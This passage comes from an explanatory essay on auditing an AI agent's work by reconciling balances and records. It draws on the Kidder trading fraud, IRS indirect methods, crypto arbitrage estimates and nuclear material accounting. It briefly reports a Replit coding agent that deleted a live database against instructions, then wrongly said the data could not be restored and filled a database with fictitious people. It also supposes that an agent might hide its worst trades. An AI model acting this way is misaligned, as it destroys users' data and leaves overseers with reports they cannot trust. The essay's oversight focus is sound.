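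This check would have come late but still been useful, because by the middle of 1993 the swaps had added about $99 million of false profit since the start of 1992, less than a third of the eventual total. A stricter check, against the strips that Kidder owned or had borrowed, could have raised the alarm sooner. It could also have raised false alarms, since a dealer may legitimately plan to buy the strips it needs before settlement.

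Kidder had something close to a quantity ledger. The desk that obtained securities for delivery struggled to keep up with Jett's swaps, so from about the start of 1993 Jett's team wrote many of them down in advance in large red calendars. Each entry gave the bond, the amount, the settlement date and the number of strips required, but not the effect on profit. Jett's successive supervisors, Melvin Mullin and Edward Cerullo, saw the profits but didn't know the calendars existed. In spring 1993 James Rizzi, who worked on the delivery desk, complained that his colleagues would gather strips for swaps that then didn't settle. Cerullo's assistant, David Bernstein, looked into it and told the desk the trades were real.

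That May, Bernstein also asked Jett how the software priced the swaps. Bernstein drew up the accounting entries, concluded that a forward swap had no immediate effect on profit, and relied on that conclusion until March 1994. A swap's profit was hard to trace, partly because the accounting systems broke one swap into as many as 62 separate "trades", and every one had to be found and recalculated. When Bernstein finally asked where the profits came from, as trading desks routinely do in profit-and-loss attribution, he found more than $300 million that existed only because of unsettled swaps. Kidder fired Jett on April 17, 1994, and General Electric took a charge of $350 million before tax.

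Jett argued that the strategy was legitimate and that its profits had merely been recorded early. He said the forward swap was one part of a three-part trade. Kidder would also buy the strips, whose price would rise until settlement, and sell bond futures to protect itself against changes in interest rates. Buying the strips could have earned something, but an expert witness for the SEC's staff calculated that the cost of borrowing money to buy them and of selling the futures would have offset nearly all the gain. Jett's own expert didn't believe that the strategy could have earned as much as Jett claimed. Jett also didn't buy all the strips that the swaps required, which would have been impossible for some bonds.

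Jett also argued that Kidder knew, citing the red calendars, the firm's daily reports and the May 1993 conversations. He said that during a drive to shrink the firm's balance sheet, Bernstein had told him to postpone settlements. The law judge found that Jett had told Bernstein nothing false in May 1993 and that Bernstein had encouraged the postponements. But she also found that Jett knew Bernstein had misunderstood and did not correct him. When asked at other times where the profits came from, Jett named customer business, price differences between bonds and strips, and bets on interest rates. The Commission thought it highly implausible that managers who understood the scheme would have let hundreds of millions of dollars in imaginary profit accumulate until it inevitably came to light.

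The two rulings differed on whether this was securities fraud. The law judge found that Jett intended to deceive Kidder, but the relevant laws cover only fraud connected with the purchase or sale of securities. Because the swaps were not purchases or sales, she held Jett responsible only for the false entries in Kidder's books. The Commission agreed that the swaps were not real trades but still found fraud. Kidder had bought real securities to carry out some of Jett's instructions, and the false profits had hidden losses on real trading and led Kidder to let Jett trade more. The Commission also reasoned that presenting something as a securities trade when it was not one could itself be fraud. It barred Jett from working for brokers and dealers and ordered Jett to give up $8.21 million in bonuses and pay a $200,000 penalty.

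People who examined the case disagreed about what Jett and Kidder's managers knew. Federal prosecutors brought no charges, and two of three arbitrators in a separate dispute rejected Kidder's claims for money from Jett. Falkenstein, writing before the Commission's opinion, thought fraud was impossible to prove because Jett had traded so openly. The $74.7 million loss doesn't depend on which view is right.

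The law judge cleared Kidder of keeping false order tickets and daily transaction records because these accurately showed the swaps that Jett had entered. This smaller finding may be the most useful one for someone who oversees an agent, because the software had calculated an imaginary profit from correct action records.

### Files, data, tokens and code

Counting works for shirts and strips because the units one person gains are either lost by someone else or made by a known recipe. Many things a software agent handles don't follow either rule.

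If the shop's agent copies the file that contains its shirt design, the shop has two files but still only one design. Copying doesn't consume the original, so the agent can make any number of copies without making the shop richer. Under McCarthy and colleagues' definition, a resource must be scarce and somebody must control it. The exclusive right to print the design is scarce, but a spare copy hardly is. If the agent emails the file to a competitor, the shop has as many files as before but loses exclusive control of the design. The overseer therefore needs a record of who holds copies and who has permission to use them.

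An agent may lose nothing by deleting one of two copies of a file, but if it deletes the last copy, it may lose whatever time and resources it would take to recreate the contents. The command looks the same in the log in both cases.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for people who run software companies called SaaStr, reported on X that a coding agent had deleted his application's live database. He was building the application with the agent on Replit, an online programming platform, and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep test databases separate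 from live ones.

An overseer who relied on the agent's self-report would have counted the whole database as lost. The true loss was mostly Lemkin's time, because the platform had kept a snapshot of the system's earlier state, independent of the agent's records. A quantity ledger would show a large decrease followed by an equal increase. Lemkin also reported that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 people who did not exist. A ledger that counted only rows would have shown those as a gain, so someone also has to check a sample of the records.

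Crypto tokens are easier to count but harder to value. Whoever controls a token's program can often issue new units at almost no cost, without buying them from anyone. The count can be checked because the units issued minus the units destroyed must equal the total in all holders' accounts. Suppose the shop's agent issues a million tokens to itself and sells 1,000 of them for $10. The sale shows only that someone would pay $10 for 1,000 tokens, which doesn't justify valuing the remaining 999,000 at the same price, for a total of $9,990. Until there are buyers for the rest, it is safer to record $10 in cash and 999,000 tokens with no assigned value.

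The effect of issuing a token also depends on what it promises. If each token entitles its holder to a free shirt, each one the agent sells creates a debt for the shop. The effect of destroying, or "burning", tokens depends on who held them. When a customer redeems a token for a shirt and the agent burns it, the shop's debt is settled. If the agent burns unsold tokens that promise nothing, the shop loses only the chance to sell them, and other holders may gain if scarcity raises the price.

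Code is hard to value, and even the unit to count it in is unclear. Suppose $6 of the shop's $30 computing bill went on a script that reorders blanks when stock runs low. An overseer who treated the script as an asset at cost would put the shop's closing net worth at $1,356 instead of $1,350. That figure might be too low if the script saves the owner an hour every week, but it would be too high if the script has a fault and orders 1,000 blanks one night, or if someone has to repair it every time the supplier changes its website. Counting lines of code is a poor way to measure its value, since an agent that replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has probably improved the shop's position. The overseer can record what the script cost and what it currently does, then wait to see whether it saves more work than it causes.

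## What can be inferred when entries are missing

Conversion entries and quantity ledgers help only if somebody has kept them. Suppose the shop loses its log. The overseer still has the opening and closing bank balances and two counts of the storeroom, and wants to know how many shirts the agent bought, printed, sold and ruined. Balances can settle some questions of this kind exactly and others only within limits. (Mistakes in the counts themselves are a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

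### Flows that cancel out

Each kind of flow changes the balances by a fixed rule. Buying a blank, for example, lowers the shop's cash by $4 and raises its stock of blanks by one. An overseer can put these rules in a table with a row for each balance and a column for each kind of flow. The whole problem then fits into one equation:

```
Ay = x
```

Here A is the table of rules, y is the list of unknown flows and x is the list of observed changes in the balances. Each row of the table stands for an ordinary equation. The row for the shop's cash is:

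−4 × blanks bought − 2.50 × shirts printed + 12 × shirts sold = −70

A bookkeeper knows the flows and calculates the balances. The overseer has to go the other way, usually with more unknown flows than balances.

Some flows also cancel out. If the agent buys ten blanks on Monday and returns them on Tuesday for a full refund, the shop's cash and stock end up where they started, even if the agent does this fifty times. A loop is a combination of flows that leaves every recorded balance unchanged. Adding a loop to any list of flows that fits the balances gives another list that fits equally well.

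### Seven transactions and six accounts

In *Inferring Transactions from Financial Statements*, Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) ask what an analyst can work out about a firm's transactions from its accounts. In their example, a firm starts with 10 in cash and nothing else. It ends with 2 in cash, 4 in inventory (its stock of goods) and 6 in plant (its buildings and machines). It also reports sales of 10, a cost of 5 for the goods it sold, and general expenses of 3.

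The analyst knows which seven kinds of transaction took place but not their amounts. Two of them are depreciation, the accounting entry for wear on plant. Wear on factory machines adds to the recorded cost of the goods they make, so it raises inventory. Wear on office equipment goes straight into general expenses. With debits as plus and credits as minus, the table of rules looks like this:

| | Inventory purchases | Plant purchases | Cash expenses | Sales | Cost of goods sold | Factory depreciation | Office depreciation | Observed change |
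|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | | | −8 |
| Inventory | +1 | | | | −1 | +1 | | +4 |
| Plant | | +1 | | | | −1 | −1 | +6 |
| Sales | | | | −1 | | | | −10 |
| Cost of goods sold | | | | | +1 | | | +5 |
| General expenses | | | +1 | | | | +1 | +3 |

Because of double entry, every column has one −1 and one +1, so an analyst can draw each transaction as an arrow from the account it credits to the account it debits. A loop is a route along the arrows, forwards or backwards, that returns to its starting point. *Bookkeeping Graphs* (Liang, 2023) describes how auditors can use the same kind of drawing to search companies' books for unusual entries.

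The drawing for this firm has two independent loops. One runs from cash to plant to inventory and back to cash. If the firm had spent 1 more on plant, recorded 1 more of factory depreciation and spent 1 less on inventory, all six balances would be the same. The other loop runs through general expenses instead of inventory. The balances would also be the same if the firm had spent 1 more on plant, recorded 1 more of office depreciation and paid 1 less in cash expenses. When arrows connect all the accounts, the number of independent loops is the number of transactions minus the number of accounts, plus one, which here is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2.

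Only one arrow touches the sales account and only one touches cost of goods sold, so neither transaction can be part of a loop. The balances fix them at exactly 10 and 5. For the other five transactions, the table reduces to three equations:

- inventory purchases + factory depreciation = 9
- cash expenses + office depreciation = 3
- plant purchases = 6 + factory depreciation + office depreciation

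These equations have infinitely many solutions, but many contain impossible amounts. If the firm returned no goods and sold no plant, none of the seven amounts can be negative. Factory depreciation and inventory purchases must then each lie between 0 and 9, office depreciation and cash expenses each between 0 and 3, and plant purchases between 6 and 18.

The extremes don't all occur together. Plant purchases can reach 18 only if the firm bought no inventory and had no cash expenses, and an analyst who knows the business might be able to rule that out immediately.

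### The best guess and where it comes from

Bounds do not depend on what the analyst expected. In the example, the analyst expected inventory purchases of 7, plant purchases of 9, cash expenses of 1, sales of 10, cost of goods sold of 5, factory depreciation of 1 and office depreciation of 2. These amounts would have left 3 in cash and 3 in inventory, but the firm has 2 in cash and 4 in inventory.

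Raising inventory purchases from 7 to 8 would remove the discrepancy but attribute the whole error to one transaction. Arya and colleagues assume that the analyst is equally unsure about all seven amounts and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The best guess is then the list of amounts that fits the balances and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the expected amounts. Changing inventory purchases alone gives a sum of 1. Spreading the correction over five transactions reduces the sum to 0.625 and produces the best guess in the table below.

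| | Expected | Possible range | Best guess | Range if total depreciation is 4 | Best guess if total depreciation is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory purchases | 7 | 0 to 9 | 7.625 | 5 to 8 | 7.25 |
| Plant purchases | 9 | 6 to 18 | 9.25 | 10 | 10 |
| Cash expenses | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1.125 | 0 to 3 | 0.75 |
| Sales | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of goods sold | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Factory depreciation | 1 | 0 to 9 | 1.375 | 1 to 4 | 1.75 |
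| Office depreciation | 2 | 0 to 3 | 1.875 | 0 to 3 | 2.25 |

The three decimal places can make the estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose a second analyst had expected 5 of inventory purchases, 11 of plant purchases and 3 of factory depreciation, and agreed with the first about everything else. The two sets of expectations differ by two turns of a loop, so they predict the same balances. After seeing the accounts, the first analyst's guess for plant purchases moves from 9 to 9.25 and the second's from 11 to 11.25. The guesses are still 2 apart, and further study of the same accounts would not bring them closer. *Probability assignment and inferring transactions from financial statements* (2017) shows that balances contain no information about the loop part of the answer, so that part depends entirely on prior beliefs.

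Poor expectations can even lead to an impossible answer. If an analyst expected every amount to be zero, their best guess for office depreciation would be −1.5, because a bell curve allows negative amounts. Checking the guess against the bounds would catch the error.

Good background knowledge can narrow an answer considerably. *Notes on Bayesian updating from financial statements* works through a firm with ten kinds of transaction, eight accounts and three loops, where the analyst is surer of some amounts than of others. Customers' unpaid bills rose by 10 while sales added 70 to them, so 60 must have left the account, either paid by customers or written off as bad debts. The analyst was unsure how much customers had paid, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of about 3.2, but was fairly sure that bad debts were small. Combining this knowledge with the balances gives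 an estimate of 58.2 for payments, with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

### Which extra record to ask for

Suppose Arya and colleagues' analyst now learns that total depreciation was 4. Plant rose by 6 despite this depreciation, so the firm must have bought 10 of plant, which removes one loop. The other four uncertain amounts can still vary, but only together. If factory depreciation is 1 higher, office depreciation and inventory purchases are each 1 lower, and cash expenses are 1 higher. The possible range for inventory purchases shrinks from 0–9 to 5–8, although the new figure covers only depreciation.

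A record does not help if it only repeats what the balances imply. For example, learning that the firm paid out 18 in cash altogether would leave both loops in place, because sales of 10 and a fall in cash of 8 already imply that total.

In this model, the remaining uncertainty depends on the table of rules and on how sure the analyst was beforehand, not on the observed balances. An overseer can therefore find the loops before an agent starts work and arrange to receive records that break them.

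A record can also change a judgement about something seemingly unrelated. Arya and colleagues imagine two equally common types of firm, identical except that one buys 8 of inventory on average and the other 7. Given the balances above, the chance that the firm is the heavier buyer is 58%. Learning that depreciation was 4 lowers that chance to 47%, even though both types have the same average depreciation. The higher depreciation accounts for more of the rise in inventory, so purchases account for less. Similarly, a missing record of something other than purchases could mislead an overseer trying to tell whether an agent habitually overbuys.

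### Two weeks that end with the same shirts

Printing and damage add a complication to the shop's version of the problem. Printing changes three balances at once, since it uses cash and a blank and produces a printed shirt, so it can't be drawn as a single arrow. The equation Ay = x still works. With the shop's usual prices, there are four unknown flows and three balances, which leaves one loop. The table compares the actual week with a false one:

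| | Actual week | False week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks bought | 100 | 119 | +19 |
| Shirts printed | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Printed shirts sold | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Blanks ruined | 10 | 21 | +11 |
| Change in cash | −$70 | −$70 | 0 |
| Change in blank shirts | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Change in printed shirts | +20 | +20 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the loop. The shop spends $76 on 19 more blanks and $20 on printing eight of them, then sells those eight for $96. If water ruins the other 11 blanks, the shop has the same cash and stock as before.

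Both weeks end in the same position, so the net effect is the same. After the $30 computing bill, the shop is $150 better off at cost. But in the false week the agent made $264 on its sales instead of $220, and lost $84 to damage instead of $40. An owner deciding whether to fix the storeroom roof would want to know which of these happened, and counting the cash and shirts can't show that.

Requiring every flow to be non-negative sets only a lower limit for the shop, whereas it set limits in both directions for Arya and colleagues' firm. In both of that firm's loops, one amount falls as the others rise, so some amount eventually reaches zero in either direction. In the shop's loop, all four flows rise together, so there is no upper limit. The agent might have gone round it twice, buying 138 blanks and ruining 32, or ten times. There is a lower limit because shirts come in whole numbers, and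 the next smaller set of flows that fits the records would include −1 ruined blanks. The overseer can therefore be sure that the agent bought at least 100 blanks and that at least ten were ruined, but needs outside information, such as the printer's weekly capacity, to set an upper limit.

One invoice from the shop's only supplier is enough to work out the missing quantities, because knowing one flow in the loop determines the other three. If the invoice is for 100 blanks, the agent printed 60 shirts, sold 40 and lost ten blanks. The printer's invoice or a list of sales would work equally well, but the computing bill would not, since computing is outside the loop.

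These inferences depend on having the right table of rules. An overseer who forgot that shirts can get wet would have three unknown flows and three balances, with no loop and apparently no uncertainty. The single solution would be 82.7 blanks bought, 52.7 shirts printed and 32.7 sold. The overseer could tell that something was wrong because shirts come in whole numbers, but if the unknowns were dollar amounts, the answer would look reasonable. Uncertain prices also cause trouble, because an unrecorded discount changes the rule for a sale.

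### Trades with one visible side

Researchers who estimate the profits of crypto trading bots can see only one side of each trade. A decentralized exchange is a program on a blockchain that lets people swap tokens, and anyone can look up the swaps. A centralized exchange such as Binance is a company that keeps its customers' trades private. When a token is cheaper on the blockchain, a bot can buy it there and sell it on Binance seconds later. The public record shows what the bot bought and what it paid, but not the sale, so researchers have to estimate the proceeds from the token's market price.

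Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated that 19 bot operators on Ethereum, a large blockchain, made $233.8 million in revenue from 7,203,560 trades between August 2023 and March 2025. For each trade, they took the value of the tokens the bot received and subtracted fees and the value of the tokens it gave up, using Binance prices from a moment after the trade.

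The choice of moment matters because the margins are thin. Suppose a bot pays $10,000 for 5 ether, Ethereum's own currency. If it sells them at $2,002 each, it makes $10 before fees. If the price falls to $2,001 before it sells, it makes $5, so a 0.05% price change halves the profit. Wu and colleagues' total is also about $10 per $10,000 traded.

To choose a sale time for each operator, Wu and colleagues calculated its median return at half-second intervals, from one second before a block of transactions was due until ten seconds after. They assumed that the operator always sold when this return was highest, between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the due time. They reasoned that prices tend to move in an informed trader's favor until it starts to sell, after which its own selling pushes the price down. They left out four other operators whose returns had no clear peak, because these may have held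 their tokens for longer.

Choosing the most favorable moment and ignoring the effect of a bot's own sales on the price both push the estimate up. Wu and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound, although their search may also have missed some trades. They excluded trades that would not have covered a basic network fee at any moment in the window, because they took these to be adjustments to the operators' holdings. Two large operators paid much less for priority on those trades, which is some evidence for this interpretation. But the exclusion would also have removed any real arbitrage attempts that went badly enough.

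An error in estimated revenue causes a larger percentage error in estimated profit. The operators paid about $144 million of their estimated $233.8 million in revenue to block builders, the firms that choose and order the transactions in each block. These payments are public, so any error in the revenue estimate carries over in full to the remaining profit of about $90 million. If the true revenue was 10% lower, the profit was about 26% lower.

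In *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026) tested how much the result depends on the moment at which trades are assumed to be valued. They valued the same 2,839,920 trades at different delays. Two firms, Wintermute and Selini, had made the trades in August 2025 on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

| Assumed delay before the unseen trade | Wintermute | Selini | Total |
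|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $464,792 | $450,796 | $915,588 |
| 5 seconds | $546,884 | $478,638 | $1,025,522 |
| 30 seconds | $576,517 | $499,908 | $1,076,425 |

The total rises by 18% between the shortest and longest delays, and Wintermute's lead grows from 3% to 15%. Mamageishvili and colleagues chose five seconds for their main results because the total changes little after that. This is sensible, but the stable figure could still be wrong because every column is calculated as if the firms closed each position in one go at Binance's mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. If they sold gradually or kept some of the tokens, the real result could lie outside the range.

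Estimates based on a model of prices, instead of on individual trades, can vary much more. Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, estimated what arbitrage with one large pool of tokens on Ethereum would have earned in September 2025. They got $48 a day from a standard model in which prices move smoothly, and $1,454 a day from their own model, which allows sudden jumps. The estimates differ so much because arbitrage pays best when there is a wide price gap between exchanges, and jumps create such gaps. In December 2024, for instance, the price of ether on Binance rose from $3,542 to $3,640 in one second.

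### Entries that are not missing at random

The assumption that missing entries resemble the recorded ones is the most likely to fail. If a fault deleted every tenth line of a very long log regardless of content, an overseer could divide the recorded total by 0.9 and get close to the true total. Such entries are missing at random, meaning that their absence has nothing to do with their size or whether they were gains or losses.

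The shop's own gap is different. Its log has no entry for the ten wet blanks and would have none for any later damage, so scaling up the recorded entries would only add more purchases and sales. Best guesses can inherit the problem, since an overseer who bases expectations on past logs will expect no damage if earlier damage also went unrecorded. An agent that controls its own records could leave out its worst trades on purpose. (The reasons for gaps in agent logs come later.)

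Records can also be incomplete because they cover only one of two related businesses. Wu and colleagues examined rsync, a block builder closely integrated with Wintermute. Counting only the builder's public payments and receipts, they found an average margin of −2.24% per block. When they added their estimate of Wintermute's profit from trades in the same blocks, the margin rose to 27.06%, so an overseer who saw only the builder's entries might have closed down a profitable operation.

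Mamageishvili and colleagues found an even more lopsided record at Kairos, a service on Arbitrum. Arbitrum auctions a 200-millisecond head start for each minute of trading, and Kairos buys these head starts and resells access to them. Between February 1 and March 12, 2026, Kairos paid $151,302 in the auctions. The blockchain shows only $8,001 from customers, an apparent loss of more than $143,000.

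None of those visible receipts came from Wintermute or Selini, although the two firms made 1,004,876 profitable trades, worth an estimated $2.5 million to them, while Kairos controlled the head start. They probably paid by private subscription. The 39,521 payments on the blockchain averaged about 20 cents. If the two firms had paid that much for each of their profitable trades, Kairos would have received another $203,000 or so and made a profit of about $60,000. But there is no reason to think a large trading firm's subscription costs the same per trade as a small customer's single payment. Mamageishvili and colleagues therefore leave open how Kairos and the two firms split the gain.

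## Working backwards from what is held at the start and the end

A taxpayer who hides income chooses which sales to leave out of the books, so an investigator learns little about the hidden sales by scaling up the recorded ones. Savings and property are harder to hide. If someone reports an income of $20,000, has $50,000 more in the bank at the end of the year than at the start, and has received no gifts or loans, the reported income is almost certainly too low.

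The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), relies on this reasoning in criminal cases. *Methods of Proof* (2024), part of the IRS manual for criminal investigators, describes several versions of it. An overseer can use most of them on an agent whose log is missing or untrustworthy.

### Finding the missing items one by one

Investigators try a direct method before any of these. In the specific-items method, they look for individual receipts or expenses that the tax return got wrong. For hidden income, the formula is:

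```
omitted income = receipts confirmed by outside evidence − receipts on the tax return
```

In an example from the IRS, a self-employed geologist reported $24,000 from three clients. An investigator asked the clients what they had paid and found another $38,000. The investigator then used the geologist's bank records to find a fourth client, who had paid $13,000 and was missing from the return. The omitted income came to $51,000, more than twice the amount reported.

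The IRS prefers this method because it is easiest to present at trial and hardest for a taxpayer to rebut. Each omission it identifies is a specific payment from a named client on a known date. The shop's overseer could do the same by asking the supplier, the printer and the bank for their records for the week.

The method works best when a few large payers provide most of the income. A bar or grocery store has many customers who pay small sums, and investigators can seldom match those payments to the return. Like any check against other parties' records, the method also misses events that involved nobody else, such as the damage to the blanks.

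### Four indirect methods

The net worth method is meant mainly for taxpayers whose books are missing or inadequate. It has four steps. Suppose a plumber's net worth rises from $40,000 to $70,000 in a year:

1. Subtract the opening net worth from the closing net worth. The increase is $30,000.
2. Add living expenses and other spending that the taxpayer cannot deduct, and subtract receipts that are not taxable. If the plumber spent $35,000 on living and inherited $10,000, the result is $55,000.
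3. Subtract the deductions and exemptions that the law allows. If these are $15,000, taxable income is $40,000.
4. Subtract the taxable income on the return. If the plumber reported $25,000, the unreported income is $15,000.

The first two steps rearrange the balance equation by removing the flows that were not earnings and treating the rest as income. For the shop, money the owner put in would count like the inheritance, and money the owner took out would count like living expenses. The owner did neither during the week, so the method gives the same $150 gain as before.

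The result is only as accurate as the two positions and the values in them. IRS investigators value assets at cost because a rise or fall in market value doesn't affect taxable income until the owner realizes it, usually by selling. An overseer who copied this rule would report a gain of $150 even after the price of blanks fell, and would have to deduct the $100 loss separately. Some taxpayers instead list their stock at retail price. If the shop's agent valued its 20 printed shirts at $12 each instead of $6.50, closing net worth would rise by $110 and the week's gain would appear to be $260.

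Some people earn a great deal and have nothing left at the end of the year. For them, investigators use the expenditures method:

```
income = money spent, saved or used to repay debts − money from non-taxable sources
```

If the plumber had spent the extra $30,000 on holidays, net worth would not have changed but spending would have been $65,000. Subtracting the $10,000 inheritance still gives an income of $55,000. The method fails if some of the money came from an asset the investigator didn't know about, such as a boat that the plumber sold in January.

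The IRS recommends calculating income by both methods to strengthen a case. However, both use the same assets, debts and spending, so their agreement mainly rules out arithmetic mistakes. If an investigator overlooks a boat, for example, both methods will give the same wrong income.

The bank deposits method starts from the fact that a person who receives money can only spend it, deposit it or hoard it:

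```
gross receipts = deposits + spending in cash + increase in cash on hand
               − deposits and other items that are not income
```

Calculating the last term takes most of the work. A transfer between two of the taxpayer's accounts looks like a new receipt, and so does a loan. Investigators also subtract cash withdrawals, because the taxpayer may have spent that cash, and the money would then be counted twice. For the shop, this term would also include any money the owner paid in.

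The Journal of Accountancy's *Underreported Income* (2002) describes a case based on deposits. Barbara and Robert Bacon, whose company ran a restaurant and bar, deposited several million dollars more than the taxable income they reported for 1988 to 1991. Their records didn't show where the extra money came from, and an appeals court accepted the IRS's reconstruction. This was a civil case, in which the taxpayer has to show that the tax authority is wrong.

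This method can miss income that a taxpayer receives and spends in cash. Investigators may include cash spending only if they can document it, and they often can't for things like groceries and gasoline, so the estimate may be too low.

The unit and volume method multiplies the number of units sold by the price of each:

```
sales = units sold × price per unit
```

In the IRS example, a manufacturer made 92 machines and sold them for an average of $1,100, so its sales should have been $101,200. It reported $93,500, leaving out $7,700. The number of units may come from someone with no stake in the taxpayer's income. Funeral directors, for instance, have to report each burial to the town where it takes place. An outside count like this checks the other methods better than they check each other.

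This method works for businesses that sell a few similar things at steady prices. It gives wrong results if prices vary or some units were never sold. If the shop's agent gave away five printed shirts, the overseer would conclude that it had hidden $60 of sales. A related method applies the typical markup for a trade to the taxpayer's costs. The IRS restricts its use, partly because markups differ with a shop's size, location and pricing policy.

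Applied to the shop's week, the four methods give these results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth | $1,350 − $1,200 | Gain of $150 |
| Expenditures | $250 added to stock − $70 drawn from cash − $30 of new debt | Gain of $150 |
| Bank deposits | $480 deposited − $300 cost of goods − $30 computing | Gain of $150 |
| Unit and volume | (60 shirts printed − 20 left) × $12 | Sales of $480 |

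The $300 in the third row comes from a standard formula for the cost of goods sold, which is opening stock plus purchases minus closing stock ($200 + $550 − $450). But the 40 shirts the shop sold cost only $260. The other $40 is the cost of the ruined blanks, which the formula counts as sold because they are no longer in stock. The gain is correct, but the cost of goods sold includes the damage without showing it separately, and it would include a theft in the same way.

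### Holland v. United States

A person who spends old savings can seem to have earned that money this year. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Holland v. United States* (1954). The government had calculated that the net worth of the Hollands, who ran a hotel, rose by $32,000 during 1948, while they had reported a taxable income of $10,211. The Hollands replied that the government had left out of their opening net worth $104,000 in cash saved before 1933.

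Just over a fifth of the hoard would have explained the $21,789 difference between the two figures, if they had kept that much until 1948 and then spent it on assets that the government counted.

The government had no direct evidence that the hoard didn't exist, so it relied on the Hollands' financial history. They had endured hardship between 1926 and 1940, which people with $104,000 in cash could have avoided. From 1946 to 1948 they paid for hotel improvements and other assets in installments, as if from earnings. Their tax returns, going back to 1913, showed too little income for them to have saved much. The Court found this convincing and upheld their convictions for tax evasion.

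It also set limits on the method. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2001) quotes the Court's warning that the method is "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts must examine its use closely. The government must establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty, though not with mathematical precision. In *Merritt v. United States*, an appeals court took this to mean that the government must account for every asset it knows about.

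The government must also have evidence that the increase came from taxable income, and evidence of a likely source is usually enough. The Hollands' hotel, for example, had apparently become busier, yet they reported only about a quarter of the profit that its previous managers had declared for a comparable period. In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the government need not identify a likely source if its evidence rules out every non-taxable source.

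Investigators must also pursue reasonable leads. If a taxpayer says the money was a loan from a friend, they should interview the friend and find out whether the friend could have afforded it. If they don't, the judge may treat the explanation as true. But the Court accepted that the government had not looked into some of the distant events the Hollands mentioned, because other evidence showed what the Hollands owned on January 1, 1946, whatever they had owned in 1933. When a taxpayer offers no explanation, the government doesn't have to disprove every possible one.

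An agent's self-report can be a lead of this kind. If the shop's agent says that ten blanks got wet, its overseer should look for the wet shirts or ask whoever threw them away, rather than accept the report as proof or ignore it.

The Court required separate evidence that a taxpayer had acted willfully, because a gap between income and wealth doesn't prove intent. In the Hollands' case, the evidence was a consistent pattern of underreporting large amounts and leaving income out of the books. Similarly, ten missing shirts don't show that an agent stole or concealed anything.

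Although the government had found no false entries in the Hollands' books, the Court allowed it to look beyond them. The Court concluded that the books were "more consistent than truthful" because income had disappeared before anyone recorded it.

### Errors in the opening position

In the shop example, the calculated gain depends heavily on the opening count. If there were 80 blanks on the shelf at the start of the week instead of 50, the extra 30, at $4 each, would raise the opening position from $1,200 to $1,320. The closing position would still be $1,350, so the gain at cost would fall from $150 to $30.

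The correction also changes the explanation of the week's result. The shop started with 80 blanks, bought 100 and printed 60, so it should have 120 left. It has only 80, which means 40 are missing instead of ten, and the loss is $160 instead of $40. The margin on sales is still $220. An overseer who relied on the wrong opening count would judge the agent's selling correctly but underestimate how much stock was missing.

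Leaving an asset out of both positions doesn't change the calculated gain if the asset's value stays the same. If the shop keeps $200 in a safe all week and nobody counts it, the gain is still $150. IRS investigators can use this when they know that a taxpayer had some cash but not how much. They enter a dash instead of an amount, but only if the evidence shows that the cash stayed constant or increased. If it increased, leaving it out understates the taxpayer's income, which is an error in the taxpayer's favor. They can't use a dash to answer a claim like the Hollands', because spending a hoard makes it smaller.

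Each closing count is also the opening count for the next period. If someone counts 90 blanks on Saturday when there are 80, this week's gain will be $40 too high. If the next count is correct, next week's gain will be $40 too low and the total for the two weeks will be right.

When nobody counted at the start, older records may still set an upper limit on what was there. In an IRS example, a taxpayer had $105,000 available between 1991 and 1996 and spent $50,000 of it on living expenses. Investigators traced another $52,000 into known assets, so the taxpayer could have had no more than $3,000 in cash at the end of 1996. The calculation has to start from a date when the taxpayer's cash is known, such as just after a bankruptcy. The shop's overseer could use the supplier's records in the same way. If the supplier had only ever sold the shop 60 blanks before that week, the shop could not have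 started the week with 80.

Reconstructing an opening position can take an enormous amount of work. In one case, investigators contacted 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders. In another, which the Justice Department presents as a good example of thoroughness, they spent three and a half years and interviewed nearly 300 potential witnesses. An overseer can avoid most of this by counting everything before the agent starts work. (For software, a saved copy of the system's state serves the same purpose, as a later section explains.)

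### Telling a loss from a counting error

Even with an opening count, the overseer may not know what a gap means. Suppose nobody recorded the wet blanks. The records imply that 90 blanks should be left, but a count finds 80. Either ten blanks are missing or someone miscounted.

Nuclear plants face this question with uranium and plutonium, which someone might divert to make weapons. They calculate a figure called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a US glossary entry that draws on definitions from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the formula:

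```
MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE
```

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. For the shop's blanks, MUF is (50 + 100 − 60) − 80 = 10. MUF is the unexplained difference in the balance equation with the sign reversed, so a positive MUF means something is missing.

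The Department of Energy treats separate items and bulk material differently. In an area that handles items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In one that handles bulk material, such as a liquid, some MUF is normal because measurements are never exact and processing makes the material harder to track.

Shirts are items, so after careful counts even one missing shirt would need an explanation. But suppose the blanks lie in heaps and people count them in a hurry. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake, is 3 for the opening count, 3 for the closing count and 1 for the number of blanks bought and printed. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, so the overseer adds their squares and takes the square root:

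```
standard error of MUF = √(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19 ≈ 4.4
```

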